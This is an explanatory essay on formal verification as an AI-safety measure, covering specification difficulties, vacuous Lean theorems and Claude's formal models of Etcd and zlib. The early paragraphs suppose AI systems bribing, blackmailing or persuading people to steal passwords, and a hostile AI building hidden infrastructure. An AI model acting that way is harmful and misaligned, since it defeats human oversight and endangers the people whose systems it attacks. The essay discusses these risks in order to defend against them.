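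Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. In Dafny, a simple version for an electronic lock might be:

`ensures opened ==> entered == password`

A lock that never opens meets this specification, so the specification must also require that the right password always works. Neither requirement stops a thief who has stolen the password. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to bribe, blackmail or persuade people, so the password would need some other protection against theft.

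Specifying that a program won't damage other systems is even harder. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that a program could come with a proof that it has no buffer overflows or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But they see no way to specify that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server.

In the same discussion, Omohundro describes the aim as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI and stresses that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. Another participant objects that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

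In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". The two sides agree more on this point than their titles suggest. Verified software would make it harder for a dangerous AI system to break into computers, which is reason enough to want it, but it wouldn't make the AI system itself less dangerous.

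### The work that remains

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would help with models and specifications. In 2026, Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, described a similar division. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations can't be interrupted.

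Language models can help with these decisions, but they make mistakes that a proof checker can't detect. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of Etcd's protocol, which had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, the formal models in this test scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real software.

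Another of their examples shows how a small change in a statement can make a false claim provable. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 5 = 45. Researchers gave a model the incorrect answer 51 and asked for a Lean version of the claim. The model wrote:

`theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51`

The symbol ℕ restricts x to natural numbers, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. As with `assume false` in Dafny, anything follows from the impossible assumption `h`. Lean would correctly accept a proof, but the theorem would establish nothing about the original problem.

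Someone therefore still has to read the formal text carefully, and there can be a lot of it. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher used Claude Code in 2025 to formalise an old paper about concurrent programs. Lean checked the theorems, but more than 60% of the code was definitions, and only a laborious review could establish that these definitions matched the paper's.

Many programs have no precise specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* uses PDF files as an example. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but many files break it, and each PDF reader repairs the mistakes in its own way. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification, but it matched neither how existing PDF readers behave nor any agreed view of how they should. Formal verification has had its best-known successes with compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system cores, which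 are much easier to specify. The essay predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify software of this kind and then get stuck, because AI can't tell them what they want other programs to do.

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, is more optimistic, but also expects specification to become the core of software engineering. One shortcut is to use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. The summing loop, for instance, could serve as the specification for a program that simply returns n(n + 1)/2. AI would write the fast version and prove that the two always agree.

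De Moura also reports that Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This property is valuable, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also have it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or to be in a format that other software can read. The evidence for compatibility is that the Lean version passed the library's existing tests.

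Some specifications also involve choices that engineers shouldn't make alone. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. A formal specification would at least make such a choice public, so people could inspect it and object.
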